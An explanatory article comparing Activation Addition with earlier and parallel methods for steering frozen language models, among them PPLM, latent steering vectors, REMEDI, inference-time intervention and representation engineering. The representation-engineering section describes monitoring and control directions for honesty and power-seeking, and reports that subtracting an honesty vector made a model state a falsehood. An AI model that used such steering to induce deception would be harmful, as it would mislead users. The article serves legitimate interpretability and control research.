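# How Activation Addition Relates to Earlier and Parallel Work on Steering Language Models

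## What does ActAdd do, step by step?

Activation Addition (ActAdd), introduced by Alex Turner and colleagues in 2023, steers what a language model writes without retraining it or rewording the user's prompt. The user picks two short prompts that differ in some property, such as "Love" and "Hate", and runs the model on each. The user then subtracts the second prompt's activations, the numbers the model computes internally, from the first's, and adds the difference to the model's activations while it processes a third text. In the best-known example, a model completes "I hate you because" with praise.

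That model was GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. With 1.5 billion parameters, it is tiny by current standards, but its design is close enough to that of later models to illustrate the method.

### The parts of the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, makes one token of "Love" but two of "Hate" ("H" and "ate"), which matters below. It also puts a special marker in front of every text. The model turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2-XL has 48 layers, and its vectors have 1,600 numbers each. The model then uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. A sampling program picks one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

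An activation is any vector the model computes internally as it processes text. Activations differ from weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every text. ActAdd works on a frozen model, meaning one whose weights nobody changes.

Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which work in parallel to move information between token positions. At each position, a head takes a weighted mix of information from the positions it has access to. The second part, a feedforward network, then processes each position separately. Each part computes a result from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector, so every token position carries a running sum, called the residual stream, from the bottom of the stack to the top. Since layers pass information to each other by adding vectors to this stream, adding another vector from outside is the same kind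 of operation.

GPT-2's attention heads use causal masking, which means each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

A forward pass runs the model on an input, from its first layer to its last. Training also needs backward passes. A backward pass starts from some score of the output and computes the gradient, which is how much a small change to each number inside the model would raise or lower that score. Earlier methods used such gradients to steer frozen models, but ActAdd uses only forward passes.

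### The algorithm

The user supplies a prompt pair (p₊ for the wanted property, p₋ for its opposite or something neutral), the text to continue, a layer number *l*, and an injection coefficient *c* that sets the steering strength.

1. Pad the shorter prompt of the pair with spaces on the right until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on p₊ and record the residual stream at every position just before layer *l*. Call the result h₊.
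3. Do the same with p₋ to get h₋.
4. Subtract, and multiply by the coefficient: *c* · (h₊ − h₋).
5. Run the model on the user's text as far as layer *l*. Add the result of step 4 to the residual stream, position by position from the front, and let the pass continue through the remaining layers.

If *xᵢ* is the user's residual stream at position *i* just before layer *l*, the whole intervention is

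*xᵢ* ← *xᵢ* + *c* · (h₊,ᵢ − h₋,ᵢ)

for as many positions as the padded prompts have. Later positions get no addition. What people call "the" steering vector is therefore a short row of vectors, one per position, and they generally differ from each other.

Steps 1 to 4 take two forward passes, and the user can store the result and reuse it. Finding good settings takes some trial and error. Turner's team usually searched coefficients from 3 to 20 and layers from 6 to 24, and found that abstract properties worked better at later layers. For example, they used a "Love" vector at layer 6 and a conspiracy-theory vector at layer 23. They came up with most of their prompt pairs in minutes. The user needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access to a model over the internet generally do not give.

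### "Love" minus "Hate", position by position

For the text "I hate you because", the team injected before layer 6 with a coefficient of +5. The tokens line up like this:

| Position | User's text | "Love" pass | "Hate" pass | Addition before layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | start marker | start marker | zero |
| 1 | I | Love | H | 5 × (Love − H) |
| 2 | hate | space (padding) | ate | 5 × (space − ate) |
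| 3 | you | | | none |
| 4 | because | | | none |

The steering vector is zero at position 0 because of causal masking. The start marker comes first, so no other token can affect it, and its activations at every layer are the same in both passes. Their difference is therefore zero, and multiplying it by five doesn't change that. The same holds for any prompt pair.

"Love" is padded with a space because it occupies only one position after the marker, while "Hate" occupies two. Without padding, the user would subtract five times the activations at "ate" with no activations from the "Love" prompt to offset them at position 2, and the team got better results with the space. By layer 6, the attention heads have had six layers (numbered 0 to 5) in which they can move information from "Love" into the space's position, just as they can move information from "H" into the position of "ate". So the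 subtraction at position 2 compares something like "the text so far is Love" with "the text so far is Hate".

The last position, "because", produces the first new word, but ActAdd doesn't modify it directly. Instead, from layer 6 upward, the attention heads at "because" and at every token the model writes afterwards draw on positions 1 and 2, which now carry the addition. This indirect route seems to be necessary. Turner's team tested a wedding vector by adding it at the front, middle or end of a prompt and sampling 100 completions for each. The average number of wedding words rose from 0.70 at the front to 0.81 in the middle and 0.87 at the end, but adding the vector at the end broke the grammar. After "I went up to my friend and said", for example, the model's most likely next words included "party" and "ceremony".

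Without steering, GPT-2-XL continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you're a coward". With the addition, it wrote "you're a wonderful person" and continued similarly. The team picked such examples as the best of three samples. They also used a more gushing example as an advertisement ("so beautiful and I want to be with you forever"), which they picked as the best of thirty.

The subtraction matters. Adding the activations for "Love" alone, with a coefficient of +10, produced text that was not very loving. This is probably because the activations for any single prompt contain a lot of information unrelated to its meaning, such as the fact that the text has only just begun, and subtracting the activations for a similar prompt cancels much of it. Even subtracting the activations for a blank prompt helps.

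### How large the change is

ActAdd's additions are large relative to the residual stream. With a coefficient of 1, an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector added before layer 20 was roughly as long as the residual stream of the text "I think you're", and the coefficient that worked was 10. Each later part of the model rescales the stream before using it, so about 90% of its input at the positions where the vector was added comes from the steering vector.

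Turner's team ran two tests of whether ActAdd just amounts to swapping a few words at the start of the prompt for others. In one, they took the difference between the word vectors for "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added it at layer 20. The completions were no angrier than usual, so the processing in the layers before layer 20 seems to matter.

They also compared a "weddings" vector with putting the word "weddings" in front of the text. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. On sentences about weddings, the vector lowered perplexity to 0.875 times its normal value and the word lowered it to 0.890. On unrelated sentences, the vector left it almost unchanged (0.994), while the word raised it to 1.132. The team said that "weddings" alone is a poor prompt, so this result shows that the two interventions differ, but it doesn't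 show that steering beats good prompting.

The 0.994 is not a reliable guide either, because it comes from one mild vector, at a coefficient of 1 and a well-chosen layer. Hao et al. (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, studied steering by contrasting activations more broadly and found that it harms overall perplexity and is reliable only on text similar to the examples used to make the vector.

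### The wedding-topic test

To test whether ActAdd can change the subject of a text, the team gave GPT-2-XL the prompt "I went up to my friend and said" and added a vector for "weddings" minus a blank prompt, with a coefficient of 1. They injected the vector at different layers, sampled 200 completions of 40 tokens for each layer, and checked them for wedding-related words. The vector had an effect even at the first layer, worked best at layer 6, and weakened at later layers. At layer 6, more than 90% of completions were about weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

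This is a large effect from two forward passes for a 2023 experiment on a 2019 model, but the case was favourable because the team picked a sentence that gives the model an opening to bring up weddings. They also sampled only from the most likely next words, which makes the 200 completions less varied than unrestricted samples would be. The exact wording of the vector may matter too. The position test above used the same sentence, layer and coefficient, but its vector used the singular "wedding". At the front position, it averaged 0.70 wedding words per completion, so at most 70 of the 100 completions contained one. When the team later tried a range of topics, with 1,000 completions for each and another language model as judge, relevance rose by 5 to 25%.

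Some vectors did not work. The team spent an hour trying to find a vector that made GPT-2-XL answer in French, without success. When they tried to make the model follow a conditional rule, such as saying a special phrase after the word "goose", it produced gibberish. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but the same pair in lower case had little effect, and the team ruled out the possibility that the lower-case vector was simply too short. Several vectors that had steered GPT-2-XL, including the anger vector, failed on Llama-1-13B, a larger model from Meta.

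### Publication history

Turner and four colleagues first described the method in May 2023, in a post on an AI alignment research forum. The post dealt almost entirely with GPT-2-XL. A preprint followed in August 2023, and its title included the phrase "without optimization". In October 2024 the team replaced that phrase in the title with the broader term "activation engineering" and reported experiments with two newer models, Meta's OPT and LLaMA-3. The "Love" minus "Hate" vector cut toxic output by 17% on OPT and 5% on LLaMA-3. The team described its results on toxicity and on turning negative text positive as state of the art.

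They withdrew that claim in a later revision, prepared for the ICLR 2025 conference, after stronger methods had appeared and they had run more standardized tests. On a common toxicity benchmark, ActAdd lowered the average score from 0.127 to 0.101, while the best competing method lowered it to 0.090. On posts from a message board known for abuse, ActAdd lowered the score only from 0.323 to 0.305 and made the text much less fluent, while the best method reached 0.205. Claims about ActAdd's performance therefore depend a good deal on the version of the paper.

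### The differences from other methods

Accounts of ActAdd distinguish it from other steering methods on three points. First, it finds its vector by subtraction, without optimization, training or gradients. Turner and colleagues stressed this from the start, and in May 2023 they claimed to be the first to steer a language model with activation vectors found this way. Second, they emphasize that a single prompt pair is enough. The successor method, described in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* by Rimsky, Gabrieli, Turner and colleagues, instead averages the difference over a set of example pairs and adds the result at every position after the user's prompt. The third point, common in comparisons with other methods, is that ActAdd adds its vector to the residual stream, which every later layer reads, rather than to the output of selected attention heads or some other internal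 quantity.

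## How did earlier methods steer a frozen model by gradient descent?

The two main earlier methods for steering a frozen model through its activations used gradient descent on the negative of a score chosen by the user, such as the probability that a text is positive. The user runs a backward pass, moves the activations a small step in the direction that raises the score, and repeats.

The methods differ in when they take their gradient descent steps. The Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM) takes new steps for every token it writes. The latent steering vectors of 2022 come from hundreds of steps taken in advance and stay fixed while the model writes.

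### PPLM: turning a judge of text into a writer

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, wanted to generate texts with a chosen attribute, such as a positive tone or a political subject. An ordinary language model gives p(x), the probability of a text x in general. They wanted p(x|a), the probability of x among texts that have attribute a. Bayes' rule connects the two:

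p(x|a) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last factor, p(a|x), is the probability that a given text x has the attribute a, and a program that computes it is called an attribute model. Combining an attribute model with a language model therefore defines a model that writes text with that attribute, without retraining the language model. The attribute model can be 100,000 times smaller than the language model, because recognizing positive text is much easier than writing it.

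The formula makes it easy to score a finished text but hard to produce one. The user could generate texts until the judge accepted one, but according to Uber's *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM, 2019), this could take exponentially long because a random text can be about many other things. PPLM instead adjusts the model's activations before each new token so that both factors stay high, an approximation adapted from earlier work on generating images.

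They used two kinds of attribute model. The simpler one is a list of words on a topic, with no trained parameters. The list for "space", for example, has 18 words, including "planet", "orbit" and "astronaut". Its score is the log of the total probability that the language model gives the listed words as the next token. Raising this score also makes related words that are not on the list more likely. In one sample steered towards science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first listed word, "laws".

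The team trained a single-layer classifier for sentiment, which is harder to capture with a list. The classifier takes the average of the language model's final vectors over the text and outputs a probability for each sentiment. Dathathri's team put its size at about 4,000 parameters, and Uber put it at about 5,000, or 1,025 for each class. It was trained on sentences from film reviews but also steered texts that began with "The potato" or "The country".

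### The loop at every token

PPLM changes the model's cached keys and values, which ActAdd doesn't change directly. At each token position, every attention head computes two vectors, a key and a value. When the head processes a later position, it compares that position with the earlier keys to set a weight for each earlier position, then combines the earlier values using those weights. Programs normally cache the keys and values to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Earlier text affects later text only through this cache, so changing the cache is enough to change what the model writes next.

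For each new token, PPLM does the following:

1. Run a forward pass to get the model's probabilities for the next token, and compute the attribute score.
2. Run a backward pass to get the gradient of the score with respect to the cached keys and values.
3. Move the keys and values a small step along the gradient. Repeat the first three steps until there have been 3 updates for a word list or 10 for a classifier.
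4. Run a new forward pass with the changed keys and values to get new probabilities.
5. Mix these with the original probabilities and sample a token.

If H is the cache and ΔH is the change to it, which starts at zero, each update is

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

Here g is the gradient with respect to ΔH, ‖g‖ is its length, and α is the step size, which sets the steering strength. Dividing by the length keeps a steep gradient from causing a large step. With γ = 1, which the team used for sentiment, every step has length α in each layer. For topics they used γ = 1.5 and divided by the largest gradient length so far in the text, which makes the steps smaller where a listed word is unlikely to fit. They did this because they wanted a listed word to appear somewhere in the passage, not at every token. They also found that steering with word lists gave more fluent text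 when they changed the keys and values of only the five most recent tokens.

The classifier evaluates the text including its next token, but gradients can't pass through the random choice of that token. The team therefore fed the model an average of all the word vectors, weighted by each word's probability, instead of a single token.

### Keeping the text fluent

Optimizing the attribute score alone ruins the text. If the attribute is positivity, for example, the model can produce a string like "great great great great great". PPLM has two safeguards against this, both of which keep the output close to the unmodified model's.

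One term in the score used for the gradient step penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the modified and unmodified next-token probabilities, with a weight of 0.01. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ.

The other safeguard is the mixing in step 5. If p is the original distribution and p̃ the modified one, PPLM samples the next token from their weighted geometric mean:

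(1/β) · p̃^w · p^(1−w)

The constant β makes the probabilities add up to 1. The team set w between 0.8 and 0.95, which makes the original model a fairly weak constraint. With w = 0.9, if the original model gives one token a millionth of the probability of another, its factor makes the first token only about four times less likely than the second.

The safeguards fail when the steps are too large. With α = 0.01, the text steered towards science continued "The potato" by discussing health research at Johns Hopkins. With α = 0.1, it soon repeated the word "experiment" over and over.

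### How well PPLM worked

The PPLM paper tested the method on the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and compared four variants: the unmodified model, ranking alone, gradient-based changes to activations alone, and both together. Ranking meant discarding repetitive samples, then using the attribute model to pick the top three of ten samples for topics and the top one of ten for sentiment.

For topics, they generated 420 samples per variant, three for each combination of seven topics and 20 opening phrases such as "In summary". For sentiment, they generated 90 per variant from 15 openings. Nine professional annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 and compared samples in pairs without knowing which method had produced them. Three annotators compared each pair. The team also trained a separate classifier on a different set of film reviews to measure sentiment.

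| Variant | On topic | Fluency (topics) | Right sentiment (annotators) | Right sentiment (classifier) | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 52.2% | 3.54 |
| Ranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 62.2% | 3.65 |
| Gradients only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 64.4% | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 78.8% | 3.29 |

For topics, nearly all of the improvement came from the gradients. Ranking added little, because a model that rarely brings up religion by itself is not much more likely to do so in ten attempts. For sentiment, picking the best of ten ordinary samples worked about as well as the gradients and produced much more fluent text. Much of the full method's high sentiment score therefore comes from ranking, which does not change the activations. With gradients and ranking combined, the success rate for topics ranged from 27% for military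 subjects to 69% for politics.

The team also compared the full method, PPLM, with CTRL and weighted decoding. CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained from the start to respond to labels such as "Politics", was on topic in 50% of samples, against 56% for PPLM in the same comparison. On sentiment, CTRL scored 77% and PPLM 70%. Weighted decoding, which raises the probabilities of the listed words directly at the output, was on topic in 36% of samples, against 48% for PPLM. This suggests that changing activations inside the model can do more than changing the output probabilities, because weighted decoding doesn't raise the probabilities of related words that are not on the list.

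In a test on toxic text, done without ranking, the team gave GPT-2 ten strings that other researchers had designed to provoke racist output, and used a toxicity classifier to steer the model away from toxic text. The share of toxic samples fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. With ordinary prompts that named an ethnic or religious group, the share fell from 10% to 6% for one group and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for a third.

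In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) call PPLM an early antecedent of their approach, and their table of earlier work lists it among methods that change activations. But they also cite it, alongside fine-tuning, in a list of methods that change weights. That second listing is a mistake, because PPLM leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trains only the small classifier.

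### A vector for each sentence

PPLM computes new changes for each token of each text, so it never produces a steering vector that the user can keep. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) produced reusable vectors in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* and introduced the term "steering vector" for them. They wanted to know whether adding a single vector could make a frozen model write a particular sentence word for word.

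They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. For a target sentence with tokens x₁ to x_T, they looked for the vector z that makes the sentence most probable:

ẑ = argmax over z of Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎, z)

The sum runs over all the tokens, and each term is the log-probability of the correct token given the earlier ones and the added vector z. They started from a random z and took up to 500 gradient steps, changing only z. They tested the result by giving the model a start marker and the vector, then letting it write the most probable token at each step.

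They scored the output with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences it shares with the target, and is 100 for a perfect match. The targets were 256 sentences of different lengths from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia. The score depended heavily on where the vector went in:

| Where the vector is added | BLEU, added at every position | BLEU, added at the first position only |
|---|---|---|
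| Word vectors, before any layer | 34.0 | not reported |
| Layer 6, after the attention heads | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Layer 7, after the feedforward network | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Every layer | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Output head, after the last layer | 6.7 | not reported |

The method worked best in the middle layers, but every site from layer 1 to layer 10 (numbering from 0) scored above 95. The vector does badly at the output head, probably because almost no computation remains after that point to turn one fixed vector into a series of different words. The results for the first position show that the vector doesn't have to be present at each step. As in ActAdd, the attention heads can carry its effect to later tokens.

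The search was also reliable. Subramani and colleagues ran it from eight random starting points for each of the 64 sentences from books. For 63 of them, all eight vectors reproduced the sentence perfectly. Vectors for the same sentence were close together, and even the average of the eight scored 99.4.

A vector of 768 numbers could in principle store a sentence without using anything the model knows about language. To check this, the team ran the same search on sequences of random tokens and on the book sentences with their words shuffled. Recovery was best for the real sentences, worse for the shuffled ones and worst for the random tokens, so the vectors do rely on the model's knowledge of which words go together and in what order. Storing a sentence in 768 numbers doesn't save space, because at two bytes per number a vector takes 1,536 bytes, while the team estimated that a 128-word sentence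 takes 896 bytes as plain text. Halving the vector to 384 numbers made it smaller than such a sentence but lowered the BLEU score to 83.

Recovering a sentence has little practical use by itself, since the user must already have the sentence. But it shows that adding the right vector can make a frozen model produce a very wide range of sentences. Doing arithmetic with the vectors was more useful.

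### Subtracting optimized vectors

The team used their vectors to turn positive restaurant reviews into negative ones, and the reverse. They took 100 sentences of each kind from a set of Yelp reviews and found a steering vector for each sentence by gradient descent. They then averaged the vectors of each kind and subtracted one average from the other:

z_offset = average ẑ over positive sentences − average ẑ over negative sentences

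To make a new negative sentence positive, they first found the vector that reproduces it, then added a multiple of the offset and generated text from the result. "The desserts were very bland" stayed the same at multiples of 0.5 and 1, and became "the desserts were very tasty" at 1.5. Changing positive sentences to negative was less smooth. "The taste is excellent!" turned into a repetitive string about a bitter taste at 1.5, and became "the taste is unpleasant" only at 2.

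The method did about as well as another group's model trained specifically for this task, as measured by a sentiment classifier and by how much of the original wording survived. Methods adapted from machine translation did much better but used far more data. The steering method stayed competitive with only ten positive and ten negative sentences. The team called it unsupervised, but someone has to label those sentences.

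Like ActAdd, this method subtracts vectors for opposite examples, scales the difference and adds it inside a frozen model. But each ẑ is found by a search of up to 500 gradient steps, and has to be added from outside to make the model write a sentence. ActAdd instead subtracts raw activations, which the model computes anyway when it reads a prompt. The 2022 experiments don't show that the difference between two sets of raw activations would also steer a model. Subramani's team also added the offset to a vector that already encoded a complete sentence, while ActAdd adds its difference to the activations of an ordinary, unfinished text.

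### Learning to edit facts

Gradient descent can also train a tool that makes steering vectors on request. *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023) introduced REMEDI, which changes what a model treats as true of a person or thing. It averages the model's activations for a phrase such as "plays the oboe" into a vector h and computes Wh + b, where W is a matrix and b a vector, both learned by gradient descent from 5,000 examples. It then adds the result to the activations of one token, such as "John", at one layer, which makes the model more likely to continue "John went to work at" with "the concert hall". On a benchmark of false facts, the edited GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, preferred the new fact to the old one in 98.2% of cases, compared with 80.2% when the prompt stated the new fact instead. REMEDI is trained only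 once, and each new fact then takes just a forward pass and a matrix multiplication, although Turner and colleagues group it with methods that run a gradient search for every query.

### What the gradients cost

The costs of these methods fall at different times. Some come with each new goal, and some with each token the model writes.

| Method | Cost of a new goal | Extra cost per generated token |
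|---|---|---|
| PPLM with a word list | Writing the list | 3 gradient steps |
| PPLM with a classifier | Labelled text, and training about 5,000 parameters | 10 gradient steps |
| Subramani and colleagues, target sentence | Up to 500 gradient steps | At most one vector addition |
| Subramani and colleagues, sentiment | 200 labelled sentences with up to 500 gradient steps each, then up to 500 for each sentence to rewrite | None after the first position |
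| Hernandez and colleagues | One forward pass on a description of the fact, after training once on 5,000 examples | None after the edited token |

PPLM takes little work to set up but a lot of computation to run. A model normally needs one forward pass per token. PPLM needs at least four forward and three backward passes with a word list, and at least eleven forward and ten backward passes with a classifier. Ranking samples multiplies these numbers. The sentiment evaluation kept one sample out of ten, so each token of the final text took at least 110 forward and 100 backward passes.

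The 2022 vectors require nearly all their computation before the model writes anything. Finding the sentiment offset could take up to 100,000 gradient steps (500 for each of 200 sentences). The user can then reuse the offset for any number of reviews, but must still search for each new review's own vector. ActAdd needs only two forward passes and some trial and error.

Backward passes also need more memory, because the program must keep each layer's results until it has computed the gradient. The first advantage Turner's team list for ActAdd is therefore that it works on any machine that can run the model.

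The computation PPLM adds also grows with the length of the text, unless the user stops the updates early. Dathathri's team sometimes stopped after the first 20 tokens, to prevent repetition rather than to save time, and the text stayed on topic for at least a few more sentences.

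## How do inference-time intervention and representation engineering find and apply their directions?

Inference-time intervention (ITI) and representation engineering, both from 2023, resemble ActAdd more than the gradient-based methods do, because they get their directions mainly by comparing a model's activations on contrasting texts. ITI uses a few hundred labelled answers to make a model more truthful, and shifts the output of 48 attention heads. Representation engineering is a family of techniques, the strongest of which computes a new vector for every input.

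### How ITI chooses attention heads

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta released in early 2023, answer more truthfully on TruthfulQA. The questions in TruthfulQA invite popular misconceptions, and each comes with sample answers labelled true or false.

The version of LLaMA with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, or 1,024 heads in all, and each head outputs 128 numbers per token. To find the heads that matter for truthfulness, the team did the following:

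1. Join each question to one of its sample answers, run the model on the text, and record every head's output at the last token.
2. For each head, train a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers and turns it into a probability that the answer is true.
3. Rank the heads by how well their probes classify answers held back from training, and keep the best 48.

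The best probe classified about 83% of the held-out answers correctly, while only about 30% of the answers the model wrote were acceptable. The team took this gap as a sign that the model has information about truth that it doesn't use when it writes. The two figures are not directly comparable, though, because sorting finished answers into two groups is much easier than writing a good one, and guessing would sort about half of them correctly.

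### Which direction works best

Next, the team needed a direction in which to shift each chosen head. They compared several:

- The probe's weights, which point in the direction that most quickly raises the probe's estimate that an answer is true.
- The mean difference, which is the head's average output over true answers minus its average output over false ones. The team called this the "mass mean shift".
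- A direction from contrast-consistent search, an earlier method that looks for a truth direction without using labels.
- A random direction, as a control.

The first option is closely related to PPLM. If θ is the list of probe weights, x the head's output and p(x) the probe's probability that the answer is true, the gradient is

∇ log p(x) = (1 − p(x)) · θ

Moving x along θ is therefore the same as taking a gradient step on the probe's score, as PPLM does on its classifier's score. Moving x requires no backward pass through the language model, because the probe's input is the head's output.

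The mean difference worked best by a wide margin, with a strength setting of 20. A likely reason is that the best direction for telling true answers from false ones is not always the best direction for steering. If the outputs for true and false answers form Gaussian clouds with averages μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance matrix Σ, the best probe weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). The matrix Σ describes how much the outputs vary in each direction. The factor Σ⁻¹ favours directions in which they hardly vary, because even a small difference there is informative, but changes in those directions may have little effect on the later layers. The mean difference, μ₁ − μ₀, points from the average output for false answers to the average output for true ones.

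In the version of ITI that worked best, training only chooses the heads, and the directions are computed from averages, although the published abstract calls them a "learned set of directions".

### How ITI applies the shift

While the model writes, ITI adds a fixed vector to the output of each chosen head, and repeats this for every new token. If aₕ(x) is the normal output of head h, the shifted output is

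aₕ(x) + α · σₕ · θₕ

θₕ is now the chosen direction, scaled to length 1, and σₕ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction. Multiplying by σₕ scales the shift to each head's normal range. The strength α plays the same role as ActAdd's injection coefficient. The main experiments in *Inference-Time Intervention* used 48 heads and α = 15, which moves each head 15 standard deviations along its direction. Like ActAdd's additions, these shifts are far outside the normal range.

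ITI is often described as acting on attention heads rather than on the residual stream, but the shift reaches the stream in the same layer. Each head's output passes through an output projection, a matrix Wₕ that turns its 128 numbers into a vector as long as the residual stream, which is 4,096 numbers in this model. The layer then adds the results from all its heads to the stream. Without ITI, the stream after the attention heads is

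x + Σₕ Wₕ aₕ(x)

With ITI, it is

x + Σₕ Wₕ (aₕ(x) + α σₕ θₕ) = x + Σₕ Wₕ aₕ(x) + b

where b = α Σₕ σₕ Wₕ θₕ, summed over the chosen heads in that layer.

This works because multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and then adding. Since b does not depend on the text, adding a constant to a head's output has exactly the same effect as adding a constant to the residual stream just after the heads. The user can store b in the model as a permanent bias, one vector per affected layer, which adds almost no computation when the model runs.

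ITI's steering vectors still differ from ActAdd's in several ways. A single head can only produce values of b within a 128-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional residual stream, so the choice of heads limits the possible directions. ITI also adds a separate vector in each layer that contains a chosen head, while ActAdd adds its vectors at one layer. ITI keeps adding its vectors as the model generates text, while ActAdd changes only the first few positions.

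### How much more truthful ITI makes a model

In its best-known result, ITI raised the TruthfulQA score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, though the abstract calls it truthfulness. Truthfulness alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. Dividing the combined score by truthfulness alone shows that about 99% of answers were informative before the intervention and about 98% after, so Alpaca did not get its higher score by refusing to answer.

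The combined score is needed because TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so a model that gave this reply to every question would get a perfect truthfulness score while being useless. Li's team found that stronger shifts push the model toward such replies. As α rises, truthfulness improves but helpfulness falls, so the user has to pick a value of α that balances the two.

When each method had only 5% of the data, or about 300 question-answer pairs, ITI did better than fine-tuning. It did worse than few-shot prompting, which puts a few sample questions and answers in the prompt, but adding ITI to a few-shot prompt improved the results further.

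Another language model graded the answers, and it sometimes accepts false ones. Some of the improvement may also come from a more cautious style, which helps on questions designed to provoke confident mistakes. The results therefore show that ITI improves answers to such questions, but they are weaker evidence that it found a general direction for truth.

### Reading vectors

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) aimed more broadly to find directions for many concepts, including honesty, emotion and power-seeking, and to use them to monitor and control a model. Their basic tool is the reading vector, which they find in three steps.

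Representation Engineering first puts a set of texts into a template that draws attention to the concept. For how pleasant a situation is, the template asks the model to consider the happiness in a scenario and ends with "The happiness of the scenario is". Leaving out the template made the directions much less accurate. For a behaviour such as honesty, the paper instead gives the model the same statement twice, once with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one.

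Second, they record the model's activations at a given layer, usually at the last token, but at every token of the response for behaviours.

Third, they pair up the activations, subtract one from the other in each pair, and scale the differences to the same length. They then apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. If the differences are D₁ to Dₙ and average zero, the reading vector is the vector v of length 1 that maximizes

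(v · D₁)² + (v · D₂)² + … + (v · Dₙ)²

For representation engineering, 5 to 128 pairs of texts are usually enough. For concepts, the pairs can be random, with no labels to show which text has more of the concept. Some differences then point towards the concept and others away from it, but PCA uses squared values, so the sign doesn't matter. For behaviours, the team reverses every second difference, probably because PCA normally subtracts the average first, which would remove the direction they want if all the differences pointed the same way.

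Squaring also means that PCA gives no way to distinguish v from −v, so the team uses a few labels to choose the sign. When there are few examples, they sometimes happen to differ in some superficial way, and the first component captures that difference instead of the intended property.

The user steers the model by adding a multiple of the reading vector to its activations. When Zou's team prompted a model for a fact about the world, its output named Mount Everest as the highest mountain. When they subtracted the honesty vector, the output placed the highest mountain in the United States.

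### Contrast vectors

A reading vector pushes every text in the same direction. Zou's team suspected that this was a limitation, and proposed the contrast vector, which depends on the input. The user runs the model on the same question and answer with two different instructions, such as "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and subtracts:

vₗ = R(l, text with the first instruction) − R(l, text with the second instruction)

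R(l, …) stands for the model's activations at layer l. The user then adds a multiple of vₗ to the activations from an ordinary run on that question and answer.

ActAdd uses the same subtraction, but its prompt pair is unrelated to the user's text. For a contrast vector, both runs include the user's text, so the difference shows how the instruction changes the model's processing of that particular text.

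The team added contrast vectors at several layers. Because a change at one layer affects the layers above it, they worked upwards and recomputed the difference before each addition. For a model with 7 billion parameters, they used every third layer from 8 to 29, with a coefficient of 0.25. ActAdd typically makes one addition with a coefficient of 3 or more. The main drawback of contrast vectors is that they require more than three times the usual computation for every input.

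### LoRRA

Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA) removes this running cost by training the model to behave as if the user had added the contrast vector. It attaches small adapters to some of the weight matrices in the attention heads. An adapter is a correction to a matrix, built from two much thinner matrices so that it has few numbers to train. During training, gradient descent makes the adapted model's activations on a plain text match a target:

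original activations + α · contrast vector + β · reading vector

The loss is the distance between the two, measured only over the response. For honesty, the team set α = 5 and β = 0, so the reading vector was not used. They trained for 40 to 80 steps, with 16 examples per step. The user can then merge the adapters into the model's weights, so the model runs at normal speed.

LoRRA fine-tunes the model toward a target taken from activations rather than from example texts, so it does not steer a frozen model.

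### ActAdd in the representation engineering results

Zou's team compared their three techniques with ActAdd on TruthfulQA, using chat-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA-2. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the model assigned the highest probability to the one correct option.

| Model | No steering | ActAdd variant | Reading vector | Contrast vector | LoRRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
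| 7 billion parameters | 31.0 | 33.7 | 34.1 | 47.9 | 42.3 |
| 13 billion parameters | 35.9 | 38.8 | 42.4 | 54.0 | 47.5 |

One baseline here is a variant of ActAdd that takes the difference between the two instructions at their last token only. The team reported that this variant did better than the original but did not give the original's scores. The variant improved accuracy by about three percentage points on both models, compared with 17 to 18 for the contrast vector.

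The reading vector beat the ActAdd variant by only 0.4 points on the smaller model and by 3.6 points on the larger one. Using many examples instead of one prompt pair therefore helped less than computing the difference separately for each input, as the contrast vector does. The contrast vector did best, and it also needs only one pair of instructions and no training.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to ActAdd, which is sensitive to the choice of layer and coefficient. The paper's appendix on honesty control describes how the team chose these settings for the contrast vector, but it gives no settings for the ActAdd variant.

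Telling the model to be more truthful did not raise its score, but adding the difference between its activations on two such instructions did. This result is better evidence that steering can do something prompting can't than ActAdd's own comparison, which used only the word "weddings" as its prompt.

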